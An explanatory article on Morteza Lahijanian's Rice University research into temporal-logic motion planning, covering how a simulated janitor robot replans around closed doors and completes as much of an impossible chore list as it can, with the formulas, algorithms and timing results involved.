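# Morteza Lahijanian's Rice University work on robot planning when a task can only be partly completed

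## What problem was the work meant to solve?

In robotics, motion planning means working out how a robot should steer and accelerate to reach its destination without hitting anything. Between 2013 and 2016, Morteza Lahijanian, for most of that time a postdoctoral researcher at Rice University in Houston, worked with several colleagues on a harder version of the problem, in which the robot has a list of chores instead of a single destination and its map may be wrong. If part of the list turns out to be impossible, the robot should still do the rest.

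*Iterative Temporal Planning in Uncertain Environments with Partial Satisfaction Guarantees* (Lahijanian, Maly and colleagues, 2016) uses as its running example a janitor robot in an office building with a lobby and five rooms. The robot has a floor plan but no information about which doors are open, and it detects a closed door only when the door comes within sensor range. It has to water the plants and pick up a key at p0, turn off the coffee machine at p1 and clean the blackboard at p2, in any order. It should then fetch a duster from the supply cabinet at p4 before dusting the desk at p3. It must never enter the demo area in the lobby, p5, or go to the blackboard if its previous stop was the plants.

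In the building as drawn, the doors to p0 and p4 are closed, so the robot can't water the plants, get the key or reach the duster. It could still turn off the coffee machine and clean the blackboard, as a human janitor would. The problem is to find a motion plan that does as much of the chore list as possible and never breaks a prohibition. The user decides which requirements are prohibitions and which are chores that the robot may fall short on.

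### The people and the dates

The work appears in three papers. *Iterative Temporal Motion Planning for Hybrid Systems in Partially Unknown Environments* (Maly, Lahijanian and colleagues, April 2013) introduced the janitor example and the idea of replanning around closed doors. The janitor had chores to do, and its only prohibition was against hitting obstacles. Matthew Maly of Rice was the first author, and the other coauthors were Lydia Kavraki and Moshe Vardi of Rice and Hadas Kress-Gazit of Cornell. *This Time the Robot Settles for a Cost* (Lahijanian, Almagor and colleagues, 2015) let the user assign a penalty to each unmet requirement. Lahijanian's coauthors were Shaull Almagor of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and Dror Fried, Kavraki and Vardi of Rice. The journal article of June 2016, by Lahijanian, Maly, Fried, Kavraki, Kress-Gazit and Vardi, added further prohibitions.

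According to the University of Colorado Boulder's *Morteza Lahijanian* page, Lahijanian received a doctorate in mechanical engineering from Boston University in 2013, was at Rice until 2015 and at Oxford until 2018, and has been at Boulder since, becoming an associate professor in 2025. On the page, he describes his main research theme as "safety and soundness".

Lahijanian had started working with temporal logic in Boston, where he, Sean Andersson and Calin Belta studied robots whose movements are unreliable. *A Probabilistic Approach for Control of a Stochastic System from LTL Specifications* (Lahijanian, Andersson and Belta, 2009) dealt with a linear system with random disturbances, and *Motion Planning and Control from Temporal Logic Specifications with Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees* (Lahijanian, Wasniewski and colleagues, 2010) dealt with a robot in a building. *Temporal Logic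 Motion Planning and Control With Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees* (Lahijanian, Andersson and Belta, 2012) presented the full method, using a small wheeled robot in a maze of foam-walled corridors identified by radio tags. A command meant to take the robot into one corridor might land it in another. The team used experiments and simulations to estimate how often each command went wrong, and their algorithm then computed the strategy with the highest probability of completing the task.

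The Boston work assumed that the map was correct and the robot's motion was uncertain. In the Rice work, the robot moves as its model predicts, but the building may not match the map. The doors have no probabilities attached to them, so the group couldn't define the best plan as the one most likely to succeed and needed another definition.

### Writing a chore list in logic

The robot's instructions have to be exact enough for a computer to check. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for statements about the order of events. Amir Pnueli proposed it in 1977 for verifying computer programs, and roboticists later used it to describe robots' tasks. A robot's specification is its whole set of instructions, written as an LTL formula.

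The basic unit is the proposition, a label that is true when the robot is in a given region. As the robot drives, the planner records which propositions are true, adding an entry each time that changes. A trip from the lobby to the plants and then to the coffee machine gives the sequence ∅, {p0}, ∅, {p1}, where ∅ means unlabeled floor. An LTL formula is true or false of such a sequence. It combines propositions using "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "if … then" (→) and four operators about time.

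| Operator | Written | True at a given step when |
|---|---|---|
| Next | X a | a is true at the following step |
| Eventually | F a | a is true now or at some later step |
| Always | G a | a is true now and at every later step |
| Until | a U b | b is true now or at some later step, and a is true at every step before that |

"Until" is stronger here than in ordinary English, because b really has to happen. The janitor's chores rely on this:

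(¬(p3 ∨ p4) U p0) ∧ (¬(p3 ∨ p4) U p1) ∧ (¬(p3 ∨ p4) U p2) ∧ (¬p3 U (p4 ∧ X F p3))

The first clause requires the robot to visit the plants and to stay away from the desk and the cabinet until it has. The next two clauses do the same for the coffee machine and the blackboard. The last clause requires the robot to visit the desk, but only after it has reached the cabinet.

The prohibitions are shorter:

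G ¬p5 ∧ G (p0 → X X ¬p2)

The rule has a double "next" because the robot crosses unlabelled floor on its way out of the plant room, and that floor takes up an entry in the record. The next labelled region therefore appears two entries after p0. Even when every door is open, the rule excludes two of the six orders for the first three stops, because in those two the blackboard comes directly after the plants.

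A finite run can guarantee that a chore has been done, but not that a prohibition will never be broken. The chores form the task part of the specification, which logicians call a co-safe formula. If the formula is F p1, for example, nothing the robot does after reaching the coffee machine can make it false. Bhatia, Kavraki and Vardi (2010), in *Sampling-based Motion Planning with Temporal Goals*, use the standard term "good prefix" for a finite run that satisfies the formula however it continues. The prohibitions form the safety part, a safe formula. A single entry into the demo area breaks G ¬p5 permanently, but no finite run can guarantee that the formula holds, since the robot might still enter the area later. So when Lahijanian and colleagues write that a finished run satisfies the safety part, they mean that the run hasn't broken it and that some continuation would keep it unbroken.

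Restricting the grammar is enough to guarantee these properties. In the 2016 paper, the task part may use "next", "until" and "eventually", the safety part may use "next" and "always", and "not" may appear only directly before a proposition. This covers errands, which end, but not patrols such as "keep returning to A forever", which need "always" and "eventually" together.

### From formula to automaton

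A planner can't search a formula directly, so it first converts the formula into a specification automaton, a finite-state machine that reads the regions visited one at a time and tracks how much of the formula the robot has fulfilled. In an example from the 2015 paper, a robot in a room with carpets and a pair of slippers must keep off the carpets until it reaches the slippers. This instruction is written ¬carpet U slippers, and its automaton has three states.

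The automaton begins in a waiting state and stays there while the robot is on bare floor, where the entry is ∅. If the entry contains "slippers", the automaton moves to an accepting state, meaning that the robot has fulfilled the formula, and remains there whatever follows. It accepts even if the slippers lie on a carpet, because "until" restricts only the steps before the robot reaches them. If the entry is "carpet" alone while the automaton is still waiting, it moves to a dead state, which it cannot leave even if the robot later reaches the slippers.

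For the safety part, the planner first builds an automaton that accepts every finite run that breaks the rule. It then swaps the accepting and non-accepting states and simplifies the result, which leaves an automaton with only accepting states and no transition for any forbidden step. Lahijanian and colleagues illustrate this with the rule "never p1 immediately after p0". One state of the automaton stands for "the robot was just at p0", and no transition for p1 leads out of it, so no path through the automaton can break the rule.

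In the worst case, the conversion's running time grows doubly exponentially with the number of propositions, which is a good reason not to repeat it every time the robot finds a door closed.

### Why logic planners and motion planners needed each other

Before about 2009, few planners could handle both a realistic car and instructions like the janitor's.

A typical logic planner divides the map into cells, treats the cells as a graph and looks for a path that the specification automaton accepts. The robot can follow that path only if it can actually drive from each cell to the next. The strongest guarantee comes from a graph that matches the robot's behaviour exactly, called a bisimilar abstraction. Bhatia, Maly and colleagues explained in *A Multi-layered Synergistic Approach to Motion Planning with Complex Goals* (2011) that such graphs are known to exist only for very simple robots whose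 dynamics are essentially linear. A car is more complicated because it can't move sideways, and whether it makes the turn into the next cell depends on its speed and heading when it arrives.

The janitor in the Rice simulations is a car with three gears. Its position (x, y), heading θ, speed v and steering angle ψ obey

ẋ = v cos θ, ẏ = v sin θ, θ̇ = (v/l) tan ψ, v̇ = u₁, ψ̇ = u₂,

where a dot means rate of change, l is the car's length, and the planner chooses the acceleration u₁ and the steering rate u₂. The gear adds a discrete element. The car shifts up from gear g when its speed exceeds g/6 and down when its speed drops below (g − 1)/6, and a higher gear allows harder acceleration. The rooms with the desk and the supply cabinet permit first gear only. A model that mixes continuous motion with discrete modes in this way is a hybrid system. Its "guards" are the conditions for changing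 mode, and its "jumps" specify what happens to the continuous state at the change (for these gears, nothing).

Sampling-based planners cope well with robots that have complicated equations of motion. They grow a tree of feasible motions from the robot's present state. The planner picks a point on the tree, picks a control, usually at random, and simulates the robot under that control for a short time. If the simulated robot hits nothing, the state it reaches becomes a new point on the tree. When a branch reaches the goal, the controls along it form the plan. The planner needs only a simulator, so the equations can take almost any form. Orthey, Chamzas and Kavraki (2023), in *Sampling-Based Motion Planning*, call the method a cornerstone of robotics research. However, a search can run out of time even when a solution exists. The usual guarantee is probabilistic completeness, meaning that the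 chance of missing an existing solution goes to zero as planning time grows.

But the goal of a classical sampling-based planner is a place. It can handle "go from A to B and avoid obstacles" but not "go to A, B and C before D", because whether a path completes the second task depends on everywhere it has been, not only on where it ends.

Rice researchers had begun to join the two traditions before Lahijanian arrived, and they started from verification. Plaku, Kavraki and Vardi (2009), in *Hybrid systems*, searched for safety violations in hybrid systems, using a search over a discrete graph to guide where a motion planner grew its tree. Plaku, Kavraki and Vardi (2009), in *Falsification of LTL Safety Properties in Hybrid Systems*, then brought in temporal logic. They used an automaton to help choose the direction of growth, and fed the tree's progress back into that choice. This worked much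 better than the more obvious approach of growing the tree as before and using the automaton only to check each branch, which they found very inefficient. Their planner looked for runs that break a rule, but the same method can look for plans, because a run that completes a task is also a finite run that an automaton accepts.

Bhatia and colleagues made that switch in 2010. They also added obstacles and replaced the earlier planner's hand-made graph with one built by dividing the floor plan into triangles that follow the edges of the obstacles and labelled regions. This graph need not match the robot's dynamics exactly. The same year, Bhatia, Kavraki and Vardi, in *Motion Planning with Hybrid Dynamics and Temporal Goals*, extended the method to hybrid systems and reused parts of earlier high-level plans, with speedups of close to ten times over the alternatives they tested. By the time of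 the 2013 paper, Rice had a planner that could produce a drivable route for a car with gears to complete a list of tasks, provided the map was correct.

### One closed door

Reactive synthesis, the main alternative at the time, deals with an unreliable map by computing in advance a response to every possible change in the environment. Five doors that may be open or closed already give 32 combinations, and possible obstacles add more. Maly and colleagues objected that such methods require every possible change to be known beforehand, and become too complex when there are many. They preferred to plan with the map the robot has, and to plan again when it proves wrong.

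Replanning doesn't help, though, if no plan can satisfy the whole task. An LTL formula is either true or false of a run. With the door to p0 closed, the clause that sends the robot to the plants is false of every possible run. The clauses are joined by "and", so the whole formula is false too. A run in which the robot turns off the coffee machine and cleans the blackboard therefore counts no more than one in which it never leaves the lobby. An ordinary LTL planner returns only plans that satisfy the formula completely, so here it returns nothing.

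This can happen even with a correct map. In the room with the slippers, a carpet lies between the robot and its goal, so the instruction was impossible from the start. Lahijanian and colleagues imagine a user who cares far more about the slippers than about the carpets and would gladly accept one crossing. The formula can't express that preference, so the robot stays where it is.

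## How does the robot plan, and replan when it meets a closed door?

Before a robot can do part of an impossible task, it needs a planner that can handle a whole task and replan when the map proves wrong. The Rice planner alternates between two searches. The first quickly finds a route on the map that completes the chores, but it ignores how a car moves. The second builds a tree of motions that the car can perform, but it would take far too long if it tried controls throughout the building without guidance. The map search therefore proposes a route, the motion search tries to drive it, and the results influence the next proposal.

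Bhatia and colleagues called the two searches the high-level and low-level layers, and the bookkeeping between them the synergy layer. Feedback from the motions to the route distinguished their design from related planners, and earlier Rice experiments had shown that the method didn't scale without it. In *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026) present the layered design as one of two ways to make sampling-based planners handle temporal logic, and note that recent work on uncertainty often adopts it.

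### From floor plan to product automaton

The planner starts by cutting the floor plan into triangles, as the 2010 planner did. No triangle crosses the border of a labelled region, so each triangle has a single label.

A car with gears needs one copy of this map per gear. In the 2016 simulations, the third-gear copy contained only the lobby, the second-gear copy added the rooms with the plants, the coffee machine and the blackboard, and the first-gear copy covered the whole building. A cell is one triangle in one gear. The planner connects two cells if their triangles share an edge, or if the car can change gear between them. It assumes at first that the car can drive between any two connected cells. This assumption is often false, and the planner corrects it using feedback from the motion search.

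In an example with seven regions, Bhatia and colleagues divided the map into triangles and got 618 cells, compared with 8 in a coarser map with one cell per label. Their planner still ran faster on the finer map, by up to three or four times when the robot had to visit regions in a fixed order, and by about 50% when the order was free and the list of regions was long.

The map doesn't record which chores the robot has done, so the planner combines it with the two specification automata into a graph called the product automaton. Each node consists of a cell, a state of the task automaton and a state of the safety automaton. A link runs from one node to another if their cells are connected and the new cell's label moves both automata into the new node's states.

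For example, the patch of lobby outside the coffee room appears in one node where the coffee machine is on and in another where it is off. A robot that drives in, turns off the machine and drives out ends up on the same patch of floor but at a different node. No link leads into the demo area, because the safety automaton has no transition for that step. A robot that follows any path through the graph therefore obeys the prohibitions, and if the path ends in an accepting state of the task automaton, the robot also completes the chores.

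The graph grows quickly as the list of regions gets longer. A request to visit seven regions in any order produces an automaton with 128 states, one for each set of regions that the robot may already have visited. With 618 cells, the graph can have up to 79,104 nodes.

### Choosing a guide path

The planner now looks for the cheapest path from the robot's node to an accepting one, using Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm. This is the guide path. Its cost depends on how promising each node looks, which Lahijanian and colleagues measured with the weight

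w = (COV + 1) · VOL / (DISTTOACC · (NUMSEL + 1)²).

COV is the number of motion tree points in the node, and VOL is the area of the node's triangle. DISTTOACC, the distance to acceptance, is the fewest automaton steps left before the task part is fulfilled. NUMSEL is the number of times the planner has picked the node to grow the tree from. A link between nodes with weights w₁ and w₂ has a penalty of 1/(w₁w₂), so a path through heavily weighted nodes has a low total penalty.

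Suppose a node has area 1, is two automaton steps from acceptance and contains one point of the tree. Before the planner first picks it, its weight is (1 + 1) · 1 / (2 · 1²) = 1. If the planner then keeps trying to grow the tree from this node and the simulated car keeps hitting a wall, COV stays at 1 while NUMSEL rises.

| Failed tries | Weight of the node | Cost of a link to a neighbour of weight 1 |
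|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 9 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 25 |
| 9 | 0.01 | 100 |

A path through the node needs a link in and a link out. After nine failures, the two links have a combined cost of 200, and the planner will prefer any detour with a lower cost. If each of the nine tries had added a point inside the node, COV would be 10 and the weight would be 0.055, more than five times the weight after nine failures but still far below 1. The formula thus steers the search away from places it has explored thoroughly as well as places where it keeps failing.

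Maly (2012), in *LTLPlanner.cpp*, the planner's source code in the Open Motion Planning Library, used the same formula with one change. The distance to acceptance is zero at an accepting node, so the formula would divide by zero. The code replaces that zero with a tiny positive number, which gives links into accepting nodes a weight close to zero.

The formula is a rule of thumb. Bhatia and colleagues said they based their version on experience with such estimates and that other forms were possible. Because the weights are only estimates, their planner occasionally followed a random path instead of the one that ranked best by those weights.

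### Growing the tree

The planner uses the guide path to choose where to search for motions. It goes through the path's nodes from last to first. Each time it finds a node that already contains part of the tree, it adds that node to a shortlist and then stops with probability one half. The furthest node the tree has reached is therefore always shortlisted, the next one back half the time, and the one before that a quarter of the time.

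The planner then draws a node from the shortlist, with probability proportional to its weight, and picks a tree point in it, favouring points it has used less often. It extends the tree from that point with a random control as usual, but also rejects any motion that crosses more than one label border. This ensures that the planner's record of visited regions matches the car's actual path.

If the new point lies in a node of the guide path that the tree hadn't reached before, the planner adds that node to the shortlist. If the node is accepting, the planner follows the branch back to the root to get its plan. Otherwise it continues for a fixed time, half a second by default in Maly's code, and then computes a new guide path from the updated weights. If the car keeps failing to make a tight turn into a room, the planner penalizes the nodes around the turn, and the next guide path may approach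 the room from another side. This meant the group didn't have to work out in advance which turns the car could make.

The planner doesn't smooth or shorten the finished trajectory, so the robot may take an untidy route.

### Meeting the door

Suppose the janitor robot has cleaned the blackboard and is heading to the plants. It checks its range sensor at each step along the trajectory. In the 2016 simulations, the sensor had a range of 1.5 units in a building 10 units long and 5 wide. When the closed door comes within range, the sensor returns the door's outline as a polygon and the robot brakes to a stop. Lahijanian and colleagues assumed that it always has room to stop.

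The planner then patches the map. It finds the triangles that the door overlaps, traces the outer boundary of that group and divides the area inside into new triangles that don't cross the door's edges. It replaces the old triangles with the new ones in both the map and the product automaton. The new nodes start with fresh weights, but all the others keep theirs, so the planner keeps its earlier estimates of how hard other parts of the building are to drive through.

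The robot also keeps its progress. Its node in the product automaton includes the states of the two specification automata, and a change to the map doesn't affect those. The planner starts a new tree where the robot stopped, with the blackboard task still marked as done, so the robot doesn't have to drive back to the start. If the obstacle is a box in the lobby, the robot can drive around it, and the new guide path still leads to an accepting node. If the planner can't reach any accepting node, as with the closed door to the plants, it uses a different target, determined by the user's chosen method of partial satisfaction.

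Replanning at a closed door takes little computation because the door changes the building but not the task. The planner converts the formula into automata, the step that takes the most computation, only once, before the robot sets off. Planners based on reactive synthesis typically encode the task and the assumptions about the environment together in one controller, and Maly and colleagues pointed out that changing this controller can take a lot of computation.

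After each discovery, the 2013 planner triangulated the whole building again. This took little time, but it erased all the weights. Maly and colleagues named local patching as a next step, and Maly's Rice thesis of the same year, *Temporal Logic Motion Planning in Partially Unknown Environments*, described a planner that patched the map locally.

### How long it took

In the 2013 simulations by Maly and colleagues, the car had to visit one to five regions of an office in any order. It had either a full map or one that left out two closed doors and a large block in the middle of the lobby. They averaged 50 runs for each setting on a 2.83 GHz Intel Xeon processor. Their tables don't give a unit of time, but seconds fit the rest of the paper.

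| Regions to visit | Solution time, full map | Solution time, three obstacles missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.36 | 3.78 |
| 2 | 4.05 | 19.32 |
| 3 | 11.19 | 54.83 |
| 4 | 21.49 | 257.82 |
| 5 | 34.85 | 549.86 |

They then kept the five-region task and varied the number of missing obstacles. In the hardest setting, the car knew only the building's outer boundary and the positions of the regions.

| Obstacles missing from the map | Time spent rebuilding the map and product automaton | Solution time |
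|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.008 | 34.85 |
| 3 | 0.415 | 594.86 |
| 6 | 0.952 | 1430.71 |
| 16 | 1.966 | 3001.96 |

Both tables seem to include the case with five regions and three missing obstacles, with a total of 549.86 in one and 594.86 in the other. The rebuilding time is 0.415 in both, so one of the totals is probably a misprint with two digits swapped.

In the five-region runs with obstacles missing, rebuilding took less than 0.1% of the time, and growing motion trees took almost all the rest. Maly and colleagues attribute much of the delay to where the robot stops. A car that has just stopped at a door is very close to an obstacle, and the motion search often takes a long time to find a way out. A longer-range sensor would let the car stop further away. The planner also wastes computation because it plans a trajectory for the whole remaining task before the robot moves, and the next closed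 door may make most of that trajectory useless. Part of the time difference between the full and partial maps arose because the full map already showed that two of the five regions were behind closed doors, so the planner spent no time on them.

The 2016 simulations used the janitor's full specification and ran on a computer with an AMD FX-4100 processor. Lahijanian and colleagues left 0, 2, 4 or 6 obstacles off the map and again ran each setting 50 times. Each replanning took an average of 6.17 seconds with the aggressive method of partial satisfaction, 7.87 seconds with the conservative method and 10.31 seconds with the moderate method. The moderate method took longest because it sends the robot to every region it can still reach. Building and updating the map took less than a second per run on average, even in the slowest setting.

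Total planning time rose with the number of missing obstacles for all three methods. With six missing, the aggressive method took less planning time than the conservative one, because the robot could finish after discovering as few as two of the obstacles, compared with at least four under the conservative method.

The difference between these few seconds and the hundreds in the 2013 tables can't be credited to patching, because the 2013 figures are totals for whole missions and the 2016 figures are averages for single replannings. The tasks, maps, sensor ranges and processors also differ. Lahijanian and colleagues stated that patching makes replanning faster, which is plausible because the planner keeps most of its weights, but they didn't compare the two versions directly. Individual replanning times may also vary widely around the averages. In experiments that Bhatia and colleagues ran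 with an earlier version of the planner, the standard deviations were about as large as the means.

The planner suits a building whose map is mostly right. With three obstacles missing from the map, the 2013 car needed about ten minutes of planning for its five regions, and with an almost blank map it needed fifty. More recent planners try to shorten the wait at each obstacle. *Sampling-based path planning under temporal logic constraints with real-time adaptation* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced one that lets the robot keep improving the unfinished part of its plan and store backup plans while it drives.

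### What the planner guarantees

On a correct map the planner is probabilistically complete, which means that with enough time it will almost certainly find a way to complete the task if there is one. The planner lowers the weights for a guide path that keeps failing, but never to zero, so it never rules a path out. Given unlimited time, it returns infinitely often to every guide path that completes the task, and the motion search will eventually find a drivable version if there is one.

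This guarantee doesn't cover a whole mission if the map is wrong. Lahijanian and colleagues gave the example of a robot that can't reverse and a building with two narrow corridors, one of them blocked by an obstacle that isn't on the map. If the robot's first plan uses the open corridor, it completes the task. If the plan uses the other one, the robot discovers the obstacle when it is already inside and can't get out. More planning time wouldn't have helped the robot choose the open corridor, because the map didn't show which one was blocked. The janitor car is less likely to get stuck this way, since it can back up slowly. In *Sampling-based Task and Kinodynamic Motion Planning under Semantic Uncertainty*, Ho, Sunberg and Lahijanian (2026) tested a planner that prepares for different observations before the robot sets off, and their tests included a similar fork in the road.

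The guarantee holds each time the robot replans. With enough time, the planner will find a plan for the whole task if one exists, given the robot's current position, the path it has already driven and the current map. If the whole task has become impossible, the planner will, again with enough time, find a plan that does as much of it as the chosen method of partial satisfaction allows.

The 2016 planner has a single time budget for the mission, subtracts the time spent on each round of planning, and reports failure if the budget runs out, even though a plan may still exist. It can also keep trying to complete an impossible task, because an obstacle may leave a gap that looks passable on the map but is too tight for the car to turn into. Lahijanian and colleagues suggested that the planner could declare the task impossible once the weights cross some threshold, but they left the choice of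 threshold to future work.

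## What should the robot still do when the whole task is impossible?

With the doors to p0 and p4 closed, the janitor robot can still reach the coffee machine at p1, the blackboard at p2 and the desk at p3. Where it should go depends on why the user wanted each visit, and the formula doesn't include those reasons. In the 2016 paper, Lahijanian and colleagues illustrated this with three chore lists.

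The first is the janitor's original list, in which the robot needs the duster from p4 before it can dust the desk. It should deal with the coffee machine and the blackboard and then stop, because going to the desk without a duster achieves nothing. In the second list, the robot also has to organize the desk, which doesn't require a duster, so it should visit p1, p2 and p3. In the third, it collects rubbish from bins at p0, p1 and p2, takes it to a chute at p4 and then organizes the desk. Collecting rubbish is pointless if the robot can't reach the chute, so it should go straight to the desk.

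All three lists require the same visits in the same order, so they translate into the same formula, and a planner given only the formula can't distinguish them. The user has to supply more information, which in the 2016 planner is a choice among three methods of partial satisfaction.

| Chore list | Suitable method | Regions visited when p0 and p4 are closed |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the duster, then dust the desk | Conservative | p1, p2 |
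| Fetch the duster, then dust and organize the desk | Moderate | p1, p2, p3 |
| Take rubbish to the chute, then organize the desk | Aggressive | p3 |

### How the three methods choose

The conservative method sends the robot to the reachable node with the lowest distance to acceptance. If no regions overlap, this distance is the number of regions still to visit. For the janitor, it starts at 5 and falls to 3 after the robot visits p1 and p2. It can't fall further because the plants have to come next. The formula forbids visiting the desk before the plants, so going there early would put the automaton in a dead state. If several nodes tie for the lowest distance, the planner takes the one with the lowest-weight guide path.

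The other two methods skip unmet steps, treating them as done so that planning can continue. If the planner skips p0, the task automaton moves on as though the robot had watered the plants, but the robot's position and the state of the safety automaton don't change.

The moderate method does as much of the task as the conservative method allows, then skips the step that is blocked. To identify that step, the planner plans the rest of the task on its original map, where the whole task was possible. It skips the first step of that plan and tries again on the current map. In a sample run, the robot cleaned the blackboard and then found the door to p0 closed. It skipped the plants, turned off the coffee machine and set off for the supply cabinet. When it found that door closed too, it skipped the duster and went to the desk.

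The aggressive method skips steps in the robot's original plan, in order, until the robot can complete everything that remains. In the sample run, the robot was on its way to p2 when it detected the closed door to p4. It skipped every step up to and including the chute, which left only the desk. It skipped p1 and p2, even though it could have reached them, because they came before the blocked step.

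This result depends on which closed door the robot finds first. If it had found the door to p0 closed while it still treated p4 as open, it would have skipped only as far as p0 and might have kept collecting rubbish for a chute it couldn't reach.

Both skipping methods pick the steps to skip from a plan for the whole task, so they require that the whole task was possible on the original map. The conservative method doesn't require this, so it was the only one that Lahijanian and colleagues could run with a map that showed the closed doors from the start.

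The user's choice also applies to the whole mission, which is a limitation when a list mixes different kinds of dependency. Suppose the first list also ended with switching off the lobby lights. The conservative method would never switch them off. The moderate method would, but it would also send the robot to the desk without a duster.

### What the lemmas prove

Lahijanian and colleagues proved a lemma about the finished run for each method. With the conservative method, the run is a prefix of one that fulfils the task part, so the robot has done the beginning of a correct solution and some continuation would complete it. With the other two methods, the run is a "substring" of a fulfilling run. The word usually means an unbroken stretch, but here it means what remains of a fulfilling run after the skipped steps are deleted. They also proved that the run doesn't break the safety part, under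 assumptions that the next section examines.

The three lemmas guarantee little about how much work gets done. A robot that never left the lobby would satisfy all of them, because its record, a single ∅, is both a prefix and a substring of a fulfilling run. The lemmas for the moderate and aggressive methods are also identically worded, although one method visits every region it can and the other may skip most of them.

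Each time the robot replans, the conservative method chooses a guide path that leaves the shortest possible remainder of the task, given the current map, the prohibitions and what the robot has already done. This isn't guaranteed over the whole mission, because a choice that looked best on a wrong map may turn out badly.

Lahijanian and colleagues added that the lemmas hold whichever automaton represents the formula, but that the robot's solution may change with the automaton. They didn't give an example. A likely cause is the way the planner chooses between equally good paths. It compares their weights in the product automaton, and a different specification automaton produces different nodes and weights. The distance to acceptance can't be the cause, because any two deterministic automata that accept the same runs give the same distance.

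### Putting a price on each requirement

In the 2015 paper, Lahijanian and colleagues asked the user to assign a penalty to each proposition instead of supplying a method. The planner then looks for the run with the lowest total penalty. The specification consists only of a task part, so the planner may violate any requirement, including "keep off the carpets until you reach the slippers".

The planner compares the robot's record, entry by entry, with records that would fulfil the formula. Let σ be an actual entry, τ the entry that the formula calls for at that point, and c(p) the price of proposition p. The cost of accepting σ in place of τ depends on the propositions that appear in one entry but not the other, a set written σ Δ τ. There are two versions:

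max version: η(σ, τ) = the highest c(p) among the propositions p in σ Δ τ

sum version: η(σ, τ) = the total of c(p) over all propositions p in σ Δ τ

Identical entries carry no penalty. Suppose the formula calls for bare floor, but the robot drives over a spot where two forbidden regions overlap, one with a penalty of 1 and the other with a penalty of 3. The total penalty is 3 under the max version and 4 under the sum version. Lahijanian and colleagues recommended the max version for dependent tasks, where failing at several is no worse than failing at the most important one, and the sum version for independent tasks.

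The distance between two records of the same length is the total cost over all their entries, and records of different lengths are infinitely far apart. A run's distance to satisfaction is the distance from its record w to the nearest record w′ that fulfils the formula φ:

DISTTOSAT(w, φ) = min over w′ of Σᵢ η(wᵢ, w′ᵢ)

In the room with the slippers, the user assigns a weight of 10 to the slippers and 1 to the carpet. If the robot crosses one carpet to reach the slippers, its record is ∅, {carpet}, ∅, {slippers}. The nearest fulfilling record is ∅, ∅, ∅, {slippers}, which differs only in the second entry, so the distance is 1. If the robot stays where it is, its record is ∅, the nearest fulfilling record is {slippers}, and the distance is 10, so the robot crosses the carpet.

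If the carpet penalty is above 10, the robot gains nothing by crossing. At a penalty of 12, for example, one of the fulfilling records nearest to the crossing is {slippers}, {carpet}, ∅, {slippers}. In this record, the robot reaches the slippers at the start, after which carpets are allowed. Only the first entry differs from the robot's actual record, so the distance is 10, the same as for staying put. The planner breaks such ties by choosing the path that looks easier to drive, which favours staying put. The penalty for crossing a carpet doesn't depend on how far the robot drives along it, because the record gains a new entry only when the label changes.

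To find the run with the lowest penalty, the planner replaces the specification automaton with a weighted one. Each transition is labeled with the actual entry and the wanted one. The automaton moves as if it had read the wanted entry, and the transition's weight is the penalty for the replacement. The weighted automaton has no more states than the original, and the planner can compute its transitions as needed. The planner then chooses the guide path with the lowest distance to satisfaction, breaking ties in favor of the path that looks easiest to drive.

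### Three tasks in an office

Lahijanian and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car in a building with four offices, p0 to p3, and a conference room, p4. They assigned a penalty of 1 to p0, p2 and p4, 2 to p3, and 3 to p1. Closed doors to p0 and p1 made all three tasks impossible to complete. For the third task, they also blocked the corridors with two obstacles, so the robot could reach p2 only by driving through p3 or p4.

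| Task | Least costly run | Distance to satisfaction | Planning time with a full map (s) | Planning time with doors unknown (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit p0, p1, p2, p3 and p4 in that order | Skip p0 and p1, visit the rest | 4 | 4.13 | 23.17 |
| Visit p1 and then p3, or visit p0 and then p4 | Skip p0, visit p4 | 1 | 2.36 | 9.69 |
| Visit p2 without first crossing p3 or p4; then visit p1 followed by p3, or visit p0 | Cross p4, visit p2, skip p0 | 2 | 2.66 | 7.69 |

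The times are averages over 50 runs. When the robot had to discover the closed doors itself, the planner ran four times per mission on average, which accounts for most of the extra time. In a sample run of the first task, the robot found one door to p0 closed, planned a route to the other and found that closed too. It then gave up on p0 and headed for p1, but found another closed door.

The sample runs with unknown doors ended at the same distances as those with a full map, but this won't always happen. A robot might cross a carpet to fetch the slippers and then discover that they are behind a closed door.

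Setting a penalty for skipping each requirement lets the user say how much each one matters, which none of the three 2016 methods allows. However, penalties can't express the janitor's first chore list. If there is any penalty for skipping the desk, the robot does better by visiting it, with or without the duster. If there is no penalty, the robot has no reason to visit the desk even when it has the duster.

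Each proposition also has only one penalty, which applies whether the robot misses a region it should visit or enters one it should avoid. In the third office task, the penalty of 2 for p3 covers both crossing it too early and failing to visit it later. Lahijanian and colleagues noted that a designer could write a different cost function or even a custom weighted automaton. That could remove these limits, but the user would have to do much more than list penalties.

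### Ranked rules and revised tasks

The 2016 Rice planner gives up chores to keep the prohibitions. Some other groups working on impossible specifications at the same time instead let the robot break rules to reach its goal. Tůmová, Hall and colleagues (2013), in *Least-violating control strategy synthesis with safety rules*, considered a self-driving car that must reach its destination but can't do so without breaking a rule of the road, such as "always stay in the right lane". The user ranks the rules, and the algorithm finds a route that breaks only the lowest-priority ones, for the shortest possible time.

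The 2015 Rice paper accurately described the ranked-rule planner as one for simple transition systems, which are graphs of locations with no equations of motion. But a related planner already handled continuous motion. In *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning*, Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues (2013) combined ranked rules with a sampling-based planner and ran it on a golf cart fitted with laser range-finders and cameras. The cart overtook a stalled vehicle and returned to its lane. The Rice group tested its partial-satisfaction methods only in simulation.

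In a third approach, from *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues, 2013), the user writes the mission as several separate formulas and assigns each a reward for satisfying the whole formula. The planner maximizes the total reward in a single search, without trying every subset of the formulas. It also handles endless patrols, which the task part in the Rice work excludes.

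Unlike penalties on propositions, rewards can express this dependency. The user can write "fetch the duster and then dust the desk" as one formula with one reward, so that the robot gains nothing from only visiting the desk. But the robot also gains nothing from completing half of the formula, so if half of a chore is worth doing, the user has to notice this in advance and split the formula.

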